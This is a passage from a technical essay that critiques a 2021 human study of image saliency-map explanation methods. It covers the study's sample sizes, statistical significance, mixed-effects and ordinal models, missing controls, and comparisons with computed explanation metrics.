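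| Agreement between methods | The explanation method |

The 2021 test concerns consistency within a class. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2023), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that identical inputs should get identical explanations, and "continuity" to mean that similar inputs should get similar ones. In their terms, the 2021 test is closer to continuity, although two photographs of the same species may differ in almost every pixel.

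Repeatability is easy to achieve. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM give the same map every time for the same network and image. SmoothGrad, IG-SG and GradientSHAP use random noise, so their maps vary slightly between runs. Averaging over 50 noisy copies reduces this variation to about one seventh of that from a single copy.

Average sensitivity is a common measure of stability. Let $E(x)$ be the map for image $x$, and let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ be small random changes to the image. One version of the measure is

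$$\text{AvgSens}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert E(x + \delta_n) - E(x) \rVert}{\lVert E(x) \rVert}$$

Suppose a map has two pixels, with values 3 and 4, so its length is 5. After one small change to the image, the values become 3 and 3, a difference of 1, or 0.2 of the original length. After a different small change to the original image, they become 0 and 4, a difference of 3, or 0.6 of the original length. The average sensitivity is 0.4, and max-sensitivity is the largest value, here 0.6.

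Lower max-sensitivity means greater stability, and a map that never changes has a perfect score of zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* shows that maps can remain stable even when a network has lost what it learned. As the researchers scrambled more of the network's layers, max-sensitivity stayed almost the same, but infidelity, a measure of how poorly a map accounts for changes in the output, rose sharply. Stability may not help users either, since Kares and colleagues found that accuracy estimates were better for classes with less stable Grad-CAM maps.

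Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that a map is right. Chaszczewicz describes a dispute over whether attention weights, which show how heavily a language model weights each word, can explain its answers. Critics found that attention weights did not correlate consistently with gradients. Other researchers replied that this comparison only makes sense if one of the measures is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of explanation methods. Saliency methods that do agree may still be wrong, since two methods that both trace edges will agree on almost every photograph.

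### Computed counterparts of the rating

*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) proposes a computed score that addresses a question close to the 2021 one, for networks like ProtoPNet, whose stored examples are called prototypes. The CUB collection records where parts such as the beak and wings are in each photograph, so a computer can check which part each prototype matches. A prototype counts as consistent if it matches the same part in a large enough share of the photographs of its class, and the network's score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent. With a threshold of 80%, a prototype that matches the beak in 45 of 50 photographs is consistent, but one that matches the beak in 25 and the wing in 25 is not.

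A similar count would be useful for the maps from the 2021 study. If it considered only a fixed-size region around the brightest point, FullGrad would not score higher for covering the whole bird. The count would still penalise faithful maps of a classifier that switches between the beak and the wing.

In *How Good Is Your Explanation?* (2022), Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues keep the image the same and change the network. They train several networks on different portions of the same data and compare the networks' maps for each image. Their first measure, MeGe (mean generalisability), is high if networks trained with and without an image produce similar maps for it when both classify it correctly. Their second, ReCo (relative consistency), is high if two networks' maps differ more when only one network is right than when both are. A method that ignored the network altogether would get a perfect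 MeGe score but a ReCo of zero. Reporting both scores therefore reveals this weakness, which cannot show up in the human rating.

Sensitivity consistency, or SenC, which Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, introduced, tests whether the prediction and the map depend on the same parts of an image. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the image into small regions and hide random combinations of them, 5,000 times per image.
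2. For each combination, record how much the classifier's confidence changes and how similar the new map is to the original.
3. Use the confidence changes to score how much each region matters to the prediction, and the map similarities to score how much it matters to the map.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between these two sets of scores.

If hiding a deer's head ruins the prediction but leaves the map almost unchanged, the mismatch lowers SenC. Unlike the human rating, SenC does not score a method higher for maps that stay the same when the classifier's evidence disappears.

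Nearly all the methods Tan tested averaged above 0.6 on simple handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, DeepLIFT scored 0.351, Grad-CAM 0.052 and layer-wise relevance propagation −0.012. A random map should score about zero. Tan acknowledges that hiding regions may distort these results, as in other tests that remove part of an image.

Tan also asked 21 people to rate maps for ImageNet photographs from 0 (hardly any information) to 10 (they fully understood the basis of the prediction). Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM had relatively high ratings and high SenC scores, while plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT were lower on both. Tan concludes that SenC agrees with human intuition to some extent. The evidence is thin because the comparison covers only five methods and participants rated their understanding, not consistency. The methods'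 ranking also varied with the network and the images. DeepLIFT did best on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet, and Grad-CAM did the reverse.

### Whether people describe a highlighted feature alike

None of these measures shows whether people see the same thing in a highlighted region. The *ConEx* study tested this with the short descriptions that its participants wrote for every feature they could recognise. The researchers converted these descriptions into GloVe vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts, and calculated two averages:

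- how similar different people's descriptions of the **same** feature were, where higher is better;
- how similar the descriptions of **different** features of the same class were, where lower is better.

They compared ConEx with two earlier methods that also explain a classifier through features, Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE) and Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD).

| Method | Same feature | Different features | Difference |
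|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| MCD | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| ACE | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The second average is essential because if everyone had written "bird" for every feature, descriptions of the same feature would have matched perfectly, but so would descriptions of different features. The difference between the averages measures how far people agreed on something specific. These figures leave out features that people couldn't recognise, which favours methods that produce many of them. Participants recognised 70% of ConEx's features but only 50% of ACE's, so ConEx's advantage may be larger than the table suggests.

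The 2021 test has no such second average because participants only compared maps for birds of one species. Some trials could have mixed five species. If FullGrad had also scored about 4.5 on those trials, its maps would be marking features that birds have in common rather than those the classifier uses to recognise a particular species.

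## How certain the scores are

Samuel and colleagues give an average score for each method but no significance tests, and they do not report how many answers went into each average. Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 responses, but the number of surveys is unknown.

Omissions like these are common. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found 128 papers that had tested their explanations on people, 13 of which did not report the number of participants. Most of the 220 user studies of explanations that Peters and colleagues examined did not justify their sample size, according to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024). Samples are also often small. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), the average study had 34.5 participants, and 21 of the purely quantitative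 studies had 16 or fewer.

### Working out the number of ratings

In the 2021 paper's consistency test, 61.28% of the ratings of FullGrad were "strongly agree". This suggests that there were at least 235 ratings, because the smallest sample that gives this percentage is 144 out of 235. Some smaller samples come close, such as 19 out of 31 (61.29%) and 125 out of 204 (61.27%).

If FullGrad's 61.28% is a simple share of ratings, rounded to two decimals, the method therefore had at least 235 consistency ratings. This is an inference, and larger numbers also fit. For example, 24 people answering 24 questions would give 576 ratings, and 353 out of 576 is also 61.28%. Exactly 235 ratings could not produce c-EBP's 29.6%, so if both methods had the same number of ratings, the minimum is 297.

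The other two tests have no such percentage. If each test had only one survey, divided equally among the nine methods, there would be about 60 answers per method (24 questions times 22.5 people, divided by nine). But Samuel and colleagues break down the predictability and reliability results by method and class, which makes 180 combinations. If every combination had at least one question, each test needed eight surveys, and each method had at least 400 to 500 answers.

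### Which differences are larger than chance

A standard error is the typical amount by which a result would vary if researchers repeated the study with new answers. For the difference between two average ratings with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and $n$ independent ratings each, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{n}}$$

The scores of the best and worst methods in the reliability test, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients, differ by 0.27 points. Their standard deviations are 1.08 and 1.16, so the standard error of that difference is 0.20 with 60 ratings each and 0.10 with 235 each.

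For a single comparison planned in advance, a difference of about two standard errors usually counts as significant. But comparing every pair of nine methods takes 36 comparisons. If all the methods were equally good, a 5% chance of a false alarm per comparison would produce nearly two false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 36, which raises the threshold for significance to about 3.2 standard errors.

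| Comparison | Difference | In standard errors, 60 answers | In standard errors, 235 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Consistency: FullGrad and c-EBP | 0.59 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Consistency: c-EBP and IG-SG | 0.21 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Predictability: Grad-CAM and c-EBP | 8.1 points | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Only FullGrad's lead in consistency holds at both sample sizes. With 235 ratings, the consistency scores form three groups: FullGrad at the top, six indistinguishable methods in the middle, and DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM at the bottom.

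In the reliability test, even the largest difference between methods is not statistically significant. It would be significant if each method had more than about 350 ratings, which is possible given the breakdown by class. The results therefore establish neither the ranking of the nine methods nor that they are all equally good.

Samuel and colleagues call the gap between the top two methods in the predictability test substantial. It is large in percentage points, but with 235 answers it could easily be due to chance. The comparison with guessing is clearer. Guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of 2.8 points, so FullGrad's 23.7% and Integrated Gradients' 22.2% are within one standard error of guessing. Grad-CAM is 6.7 standard errors above guessing and c-EBP is 3.8 above. Plain input gradients are 2.4 standard errors above, which is not quite significant after correcting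 for nine comparisons.

### Answers from the same people and photographs

These calculations treat all answers as independent, which they probably are not. One participant may rate everything generously, and one photograph may make any map look odd. Ten ratings from one person therefore contain less information than one rating each from ten people.

A mixed-effects model separates these influences. A rating by person $p$ of method $m$ on photograph $i$ is

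$$y = \mu_m + u_p + v_i + a_{pm} + b_{im} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's average, $u_p$ is how generously the person scores overall, and $v_i$ is the photograph's effect on all methods. The term $a_{pm}$ is the person's particular liking for the method, $b_{im}$ is how well the method does on that particular photograph, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. The model treats the people and photographs as random samples from populations because researchers want to know about the methods in general rather than about these people and photographs.

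If $P$ people each rate the same $I$ photographs with both methods, $u_p$ and $v_i$ cancel out of the comparison. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{PI}\right)}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the term in its subscript.

Suppose 24 people each rate 10 photographs, for 240 ratings per method. Let the four terms for people and photographs have a variance of 0.1 each and the remainder 0.9, for a total of 1.3, which is typical of the reliability test. Treating the ratings as independent gives a standard error of 0.10 for the difference between two methods' mean ratings, but the correct value is 0.19. A difference of 0.27 is therefore 1.4 standard errors, not 2.6. Adding people would not solve this, because the standard error cannot fall below 0.14 with only 10 photographs.

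Dependence can also reduce the standard error. If people and photographs differed only in ways that affected all the methods equally, the correct standard error would be 0.09, slightly smaller than the one calculated by assuming independence. Samuel and colleagues do not report whether the same people and photographs were used for every method, so the size and direction of the error from assuming independence are unknown.

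Researchers often account for variation between participants but not between the photographs they are shown. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, warns that the conclusions may then hold only for the particular stimuli in the study. Running one analysis by participant and another by stimulus still produces more false positives than it should, according to *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*.

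*Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022) reports a study in which 32 people rated how well three heatmaps represented the label of each of ten images. Its mixed-effects model treated participants as a random sample but the images as fixed, so the conclusions strictly apply only to those ten images. The significance threshold was p < 0.001, to allow for about 50 comparisons. The differences were still clear. On blurred images, maps drawn from the sharp original averaged 7.83 out of 10, while an ordinary network's maps of the blurred version averaged between 3.05 and 4.98. A small study can detect a gap of three points, but the gaps in the reliability test are about a tenth of that size, on a scale about half as long.

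### Differences between animals

The class results in the 2021 study suggest that photographs do matter, since some animals had higher scores than others.

Chance alone would produce some spread between classes. If each class had about 200 answers across the nine methods, its score would have a standard error of about three points, and the highest and lowest of 20 equally easy classes would typically be about 12 points apart. But gorillas and tigers scored high in both the predictability and the reliability test, and humpback whales and rhinoceroses scored low in both. The reliability test used only misclassified photographs, so this pattern is unlikely to be pure luck or the effect of a few unusual pictures.

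It is harder to tell whether a low score is due to the animal or the photograph. A class with only one or two photographs may score low because those pictures are poor. To separate the two effects, the study would need several photographs per class and a model with separate terms for animal and photograph.

### Whether to average ratings from 1 to 5

Reliability and consistency scores are averages of answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree". These answers have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. Averaging treats the step from "disagree" to "neither" as the same size as the step from "neither" to "agree".

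Suppose half of one method's ratings are 2 and half are 4, while 90% of another's are 3 and 10% are 4. The second method has the higher average, 3.1 compared with 3.0. But if participants choose "neither" (3) for maps they like only slightly more than those they disagree with, the five answers might stand for 1, 2, 2.5, 4 and 5. The second method's average would then fall to 2.65, below the first method's 3.0.

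Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that averaging can cause false alarms, missed effects and reversed orders like this one. Averaging over several questions did not solve the problem. They recommend ordered-probit models, which assume that each person has an opinion on a continuous scale and that thresholds divide it into the available answers:

$$P(y = k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \eta) - \Phi(\tau_{k-1} - \eta)$$

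Here $\eta$ is the average opinion, $\tau_k$ is the threshold between answers $k$ and $k+1$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps need not be equal.

Defenders of averaging reply that standard statistical tests usually reach the right conclusion even when ratings are ordinal or far from normally distributed. This is plausible when answers for different methods are distributed similarly, as most of the standard deviations in the reliability test suggest. It is less convincing for FullGrad's consistency ratings, most of which are at the top of the scale. The average can't capture how much higher participants would have rated FullGrad if the scale had allowed it, but higher ratings would hardly threaten its first place.

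The choice of model also affects how many participants a study needs. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) simulated experiments comparing two text-writing systems. The ordered-probit model was always more likely to detect a real difference, and with 50 texts it did about as well as the ordinary model with 100. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing how often participants chose each answer, so that others can analyse the ratings either way. *SocioLex-CZ*, a collection of ratings for 2,999 words and 1,000 images, does this.

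### Missing controls

A larger sample would make the scores more precise, but it would not show what score a worthless map gets. The predictability test has a baseline, which is the score people would get by guessing, but the two rating tests have none. The neutral point, 3, can't serve as one because people might well give 3.3 to any tidy-looking map.

The 2021 study lacked three controls:

- **Uninformative maps**, such as the output of an edge detector, show what people give to a picture that has no connection to the classifier. Colin and colleagues used a control of this kind.
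- **Maps from a randomised network** keep each method's visual style but remove everything the network learned. If FullGrad scored 4.5 for consistency on such a network, its high score would be a result of its style.
- **Trials without maps** measure what the photographs contribute. Participants could rate how understandable a mistake is, or how similar five birds look, before seeing any map. In the predictability test this is impossible, since the maps are the answers to choose from.

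Controls of this kind have exposed problems in computed scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) included an edge detector among the explanation methods they compared. For one score, they replaced the pixels that each map marked as least relevant, and a method scored better if the classifier's confidence barely fell. The edge detector got the best result because it gives low relevance to large areas of plain colour, and replacing these removes little information that the classifier uses.

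### Measurement reliability

Tomsett and colleagues also borrowed four checks of measurement reliability from psychology. They used 10,000 small photographs and treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods. If a score is dependable, most images should produce the same ranking. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The highest alpha was 0.48, well below the usual minimum, so the images still disagreed about half as much as random rankings would. Yet the average scores had very narrow margins of error, because there were so many images. A precise average can therefore hide the fact that the best method changes from one image to the next.

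Scores meant to measure faithfulness also disagreed with each other. One correlated only 0.00 to 0.34 with a score computed by removing the most relevant pixels first, and slightly negatively with the score computed by removing the least relevant pixels first.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, got better results with mosaics of four photographs, two of which show the class being explained. Their precision score is the share of a map's positive relevance that falls on those two photographs. On ImageNet, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 across seven such scores and two networks. For precision on two similar breeds of mountain dog, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.25.

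Their results also show that high agreement does not make a score valid. On the same dogs, alpha for another score, sensitivity, was 0.98 for one network. Sensitivity compares positive with negative relevance on the two correct photographs, so a method that rarely gives negative values scores well on every mosaic. The ranking may be almost perfectly stable simply because the methods differ in how often they give negative values. Fresz and colleagues stress that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

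All four checks are useful for human ratings, but some need changes:

| Check | For computed scores | For human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | Do different images rank the methods alike? | Do different people rank them alike, and do different images? |
| Agreement between methods | Are the same images difficult for every method? | The same question, which would help explain the differences between animals |
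| Internal consistency | Do several scores for one property agree? | Do several questions about one property agree? The 2021 study asked only one per test |
| Test–retest | Unnecessary, since the same map and network give the same score | Do people give the same answer when they see a trial again? |

Tomsett and colleagues left out the last check, but a study of human ratings needs it.

### An improved study

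A new version could use the same nine methods and a separate group of 200 participants for each test. The calculation here is for the reliability test, which has the smallest differences.

- **Maps:** Participants see maps from all nine methods on the trained network, maps from the same methods on a randomised network, and maps from an edge detector. This makes 19 kinds of map.
- **Trials:** Each person rates four photographs for each kind of map and four without a map, a total of 80. Eight repeated trials near the end provide the test–retest check.
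- **Photographs:** There are 100 misclassified photographs, with five from each of the 20 classes. Each person sees 80 of them, and each photograph appears equally often with every kind of map. A network with the 2021 error rate would need about 3,000 test photographs to produce this many mistakes, and more if some animals are rarely misclassified.
- **Analysis:** An ordered-probit mixed-effects model includes terms for people, photographs and classes. The researchers choose 54 comparisons in advance: the 36 pairs of methods, each method against its own randomised maps, and each method against the edge detector.

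Each kind of map would receive 800 ratings. With the variances assumed earlier, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.07, and the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 points after correction for all 54 comparisons. These variances are guesses, so the researchers should first run a pilot and then simulate the full study, as Howcroft and Rieser recommend. If the pilot showed that methods vary a lot between photographs, the money would be better spent on more photographs than on more people.

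The other two tests could use the same plan with their own kinds of trial. In the predictability test, every method's score should fall to 25% with the randomised network. In the consistency test, some trials would mix species.

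## How the three criteria differ and where they overlap

Each test in the 2021 study shows people a different selection of an explanation method's maps. The predictability test uses maps for four classes on one photograph, the reliability test uses maps for two classes on one photograph, and the consistency test uses maps for one class on five photographs.

| | Predictability | Reliability | Consistency |
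|---|---|---|---|
| Maps shown | Four classes on one image | True and predicted class on one image | One class on five images |
| Photographs | Animals, probably most classified correctly | Animals, all misclassified | Birds, all classified correctly |
| What people do | Pick the true class's map | Rate how far the maps are justified | Rate how far the maps mark the same parts |
| Can an answer be wrong? | Yes | No | Not as scored |
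| Guessing or neutral level | 25% | 3 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| What a high score does not show | That people can predict the classifier | That the maps show why the classifier erred | That the classifier used the marked parts |

The consistency question almost has a right answer, since researchers could check the ratings against the part locations recorded with the bird photographs. They can't check the reliability ratings in this way, because "justified" has several meanings and nobody knows why the network made each mistake.

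A high predictability score needs maps that differ along a row, while a high consistency score needs maps that match down a column. One method could manage both, for example by marking the flank in every map for "tiger" and the ears in every map for "bobcat". The two aims conflict only when a method's maps partly trace the animal, whatever the class. Suppose that each map is a blend

$$M(x, c) = \lambda\, O(x) + (1 - \lambda)\, E(x, c)$$

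where $O(x)$ is the outline of the animal in photograph $x$, $E(x, c)$ is the evidence for class $c$, and $\lambda$ is the outline's share. As $\lambda$ rises, the four maps in a row become more alike, and the predictability score falls towards 25%. The five maps in a column become more alike too, provided that the birds have similar shapes, so the consistency score rises.

### The nine methods' ranks

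This could be why Grad-CAM came first in predictability and last in consistency, while FullGrad came first in consistency and did no better than guessing in predictability. The ranks of all nine methods show whether the pattern is general. Samuel and colleagues give exact predictability scores for only five methods. The other four share places 4 to 7, so each gets the average rank, 5.5.

| Explanation method | Predictability | Reliability | Consistency | Average rank |
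|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 5.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| FullGrad | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3.7 |
| c-EBP | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3.7 |
| Plain input gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| IG-SG | 5.5 | 5 | 7 | 5.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7.3 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it is

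$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods. For reliability and consistency, the squared differences add up to 94, so $\rho$ is $1 - 564/720$, or 0.22. Three methods (c-EBP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM) moved five places each and account for 75 of the 94.

When the four tied methods are each given rank 5.5, predictability has a correlation of −0.41 with consistency and 0.16 with reliability. The true order of those four methods would not change these correlations much. Across all possible orders, the correlation would range from −0.53 to −0.25 with consistency and from −0.03 to 0.33 with reliability.

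With only nine methods, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of the three correlations is close. A rough 95% interval for the −0.41 correlation runs from about −0.85 to 0.35, so the underlying relationship could be strongly negative, absent or mildly positive. This interval is probably too narrow, because it is calculated as if the nine methods were unrelated. Four of them (Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, IG-SG and GradientSHAP) are closely related, since they all average gradients over many versions of the image.

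The negative correlation between predictability and consistency also depends entirely on two methods, Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Without them, the correlation among the remaining seven is 0.22. The blend of outline and evidence may describe how those two methods differ, but the other seven show no sign of a general trade-off.

Sampling error also makes any relationship involving reliability harder to see. With 235 ratings per method, chance would account for about two thirds of the variance among the nine reliability scores. Even if the methods' true rankings on reliability and consistency were identical, the measured scores on the two criteria would typically correlate at only about 0.55.

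### Whether GradientSHAP and FullGrad came out on top

Samuel and colleagues conclude that some methods performed best, "like GradientSHAP and FullGrad". The average ranks seem to support this. GradientSHAP has the best average, and even if it actually ranked seventh in predictability, its average would still tie with those of FullGrad and c-EBP.

But GradientSHAP did not clearly win any test. In the reliability test it beat FullGrad by 0.02 points, a much smaller gap than chance could produce. In the consistency test it was one of six methods with nearly equal scores, and in the predictability test it scored no higher than 31.7%. Its good average comes from ranking first in reliability, where even the gap between the best and worst methods may be due to chance.

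Without the reliability test, c-EBP becomes the winner. Its average rank over predictability and consistency is 2, ahead of GradientSHAP at 4.25 and FullGrad and plain gradients, both at 4.5. The paper's conclusion does not mention c-EBP, although it came second in both tests.

FullGrad has a stronger case because its lead in consistency is too large to be chance. However, people could not pick out its map for the true class, which is the worst weakness of any high-ranking method. Averaging the three scores hides this weakness. It also assumes that the scores measure one general quality, so that a strength in one test can make up for a weakness in another, and the correlations do not support that assumption. The claims in the paper's introduction are more careful than those in its conclusion. In the introduction, Grad-CAM is credited with the best predictability, and GradientSHAP and FullGrad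 are named only for the two rating tests.

### Four imaginary methods

Real methods differ in many ways at once, so their scores are hard to interpret. Four imaginary ones make the differences between the tests easier to see:

- A faithful method marks exactly the pixels that affect the score of the chosen class.
- An outline method traces the animal and ignores the class.
- A blob method puts the same round spot at the centre of every photograph.
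- A leaking method prints the name of the class in a corner and marks nothing else.

The scores in the next table are estimates from reasoning, not data.

| Imaginary method | Predictability | Reliability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Anywhere | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Outline | 25% | About 4 | Nearly 5 |
| Blob | 25% | About 3 | About 4 |
| Leaking | 100% | Below 2 | 1 or 5 |

The outline and blob methods each draw the same map for all four classes, so people can only guess in the predictability test. In the reliability test, both of the outline method's maps would trace the rhinoceros that the classifier called a whale. Participants who want a map to look sensible would approve, but those looking for the cause of the mistake would not, so the average rating might be around 4 if the first group is larger. The blob would cover the rhinoceros in some photographs and miss it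 in others.

Five outlines of similar birds are hard to fault on consistency. The blob is always in the same place in the frame, but it might cover the wing of one bird and the breast of another. Strict participants would give it a lower consistency rating for this, but others might not notice.

The leaking method reveals the answer in the predictability test. In the reliability test, it prints "rhinoceros" on one map and "humpback whale" on the other, which names the mistake without justifying it. In the consistency test, all five maps carry the same species name but mark no part of the bird, so a participant could reasonably answer either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

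Only the faithful method has no typical score, because its maps depend on the classifier. With a different classifier, it could rank first or last in any of the tests. In the predictability test, it could score close to 100% if the classifier tells the animals apart by features that people expect, 25% if the same pixels decide all four class scores, and even less if the classifier relies on the background. Its reliability score depends on whether the classifier was misled by something people accept as a reason, and its consistency score depends on whether the classifier always uses the same part of the bird.

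Using the tests together rules out some useless methods. The outline and blob methods fail on predictability, and the leaking method fails on reliability. A method that scores high on all three tests therefore can't be any one of these, but it could combine two of them. For example, drawing the animal's outline and printing the class name in the corner would score 100%, about 4 and nearly 5, even though the map would contain no information about which pixels mattered.

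Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, built similar dummy methods to check computed scores. They tested these dummies (an edge filter, a centred blob and a map of random values) alongside nine real methods. They calculated 14 scores for each method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, then on 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images with one network. The scores belonged to four families: faithfulness, stability under small changes, simplicity of the map, and sensitivity to randomisation.

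They found that no correlation between scores from different families was significant for both ImageNet networks, and took this as a sign that the families measure different properties. That is plausible, but with 12 methods, not many more than nine, they could easily have missed moderate correlations.

Even scores from one family did not always agree. Among the faithfulness scores, no pair correlated significantly for every network and set of images. The two randomisation scores agreed more closely. One compares maps before and after scrambling the network's weights, and the other compares the map for one class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The second is a computed score similar to the predictability test, but it measures only whether the maps differ, not whether people can interpret the difference. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.76 for both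 ImageNet networks and 0.53 for CIFAR-10. Part of this agreement comes from the dummies, since an edge filter and a fixed blob produce the same map whatever the class or the weights. Still, it suggests that when a method's maps don't depend on the class, they often don't depend on what the network has learned either.

### Influences that the tests share

Plausible maps can raise all three scores, but a plausible map raises the predictability score only if it belongs to the true class and the other three maps look less plausible. Making every map tidier by the same amount would therefore leave the predictability score unchanged, but would probably raise the other two. That could create a correlation between reliability and consistency even if the maps revealed nothing new about the classifier.

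Differences between the maps for different classes affect predictability, since people cannot choose between identical maps. They may also affect reliability, because two maps that mark the same thing don't show why the network chose the wrong class. If one map marks a horn and the other marks water, the contrast suggests what went wrong, although it may put off people who expect every map to cover the animal. The 2021 results show no sign that clear differences helped reliability, since the two best methods for predictability, Grad-CAM and c-EBP, came fourth and seventh. Differences between classes cannot matter in the consistency test, because participants see maps for only one species.

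Predictability and reliability may also overlap because of the animals shown, since several of the same animals did well or badly in both tests. The results therefore seem to match more closely on which animals are easy than on which explanation methods are good. A distinctive coat or face might make the right map easier to recognise and make any map that marks it look more reasonable.

Samuel and colleagues show the scores for each combination of method and animal only as coloured grids. From the underlying numbers, they could calculate the correlation between the tests across 20 animals. About 0.45 would then be enough to rule out chance, compared with 0.7 across nine methods. A high correlation would mean that the tests share something, but it could come from the photographs as easily as from the saliency maps.

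### Predictability as a feeling and as a skill

A recent questionnaire makes consistency a part of predictability. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a scale for how predictable an automated system feels to its users. They began with 60 candidate statements and used expert reviews, interviews and a first experiment to reduce them to six, which people rate from 1 to 7. There are two statements for each of three aspects:

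- how predictable the system seems overall;
- whether the person has seen enough of its answers to predict new ones;
- how regular its behaviour seems, as opposed to random.

One of the statements about regularity is "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." The other is about being able to tell the reasons for the system's decisions, which is close to asking whether an explanation is justified. All three ideas from the 2021 study therefore have a rough counterpart in this one scale, although its statements are about the system, not its saliency maps.

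In the first experiment, 200 people saw how an invented classifier had sorted coloured shapes into two groups. They predicted its answers for three more shapes and then filled in the questionnaire. The scores for the three aspects correlated at 0.88 to 0.90. A statistical model with one underlying quality fitted the answers about as well as a model with three. Schuff and colleagues conclude that researchers can average all six ratings into a single score.

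This does not conflict with the correlation of −0.41 between predictability and consistency in the 2021 study, which was calculated across explanation methods. The questionnaire correlations were calculated across people, and someone who felt that the classifier was predictable also tended to feel that it was regular. People's tendency to give generous or cautious ratings does not affect the 2021 correlation if the same kinds of people judged every method.

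A second experiment compared how predictable a simple program seemed with how well people could predict its answers. The 200 new participants studied 20 sentences that the program had labelled positive or negative, and then predicted its labels for new sentences. The program added up fixed scores for the words, so it made systematic mistakes, such as with negations. Some participants saw a heatmap over the words of each example, some saw a bar chart of the same values, and others saw no explanation. Two further groups also saw no explanation, but their versions of the program had random noise added to the word scores.

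Heatmaps made the program feel more predictable than bar charts did, even though both displayed the same values, but the form of explanation had no significant effect on how often people predicted correctly. Noise made people's predictions worse without making the program feel less predictable. The correlation between felt predictability and correct predictions was only 0.05. But when Schuff and colleagues used a model that also accounted for trust and other factors, they found that people who felt the program was more predictable were moderately more accurate.

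The researchers suspect that people missed the effect of noise because they could judge the mood of each sentence themselves and mistook this for understanding the program. With abstract shapes, people had no such knowledge, and their ratings did reflect how predictable the invented classifier was. The 2021 predictability test was more like the sentence task, since participants could recognise the animal without the map.

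These experiments tested shape and text classifiers, not saliency maps for images, so the size of the effects may not carry over to images. The text experiment has an advantage over most image studies because its heatmaps were faithful by design, showing the values that the program added up. Unfaithful explanations therefore cannot be why people's predictions failed to improve.

The results also suggest that the kind of answer participants gave could explain part of the disagreement among the 2021 rankings. The predictability score measures performance, while the other two are ratings. Kares and colleagues likewise found that ratings and performance did not favour the same method. If performance and ratings generally diverge, predictability would correlate poorly with the other two criteria even if all three described the same underlying quality.

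### Separating a criterion from the way of measuring it

Psychologists have long had a check for this problem. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method of measuring it, such as a questionnaire or a timed task. Either can influence the score. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits in at least two ways each and compare all the correlations. ("Method" here means a way of measuring, not an explanation method.) The check has four requirements:

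1. Two different ways of measuring one trait should give clearly related scores.
2. These scores should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither the trait nor the way of measuring.
3. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits measured in the same way.
4. The pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar for every way of measuring.

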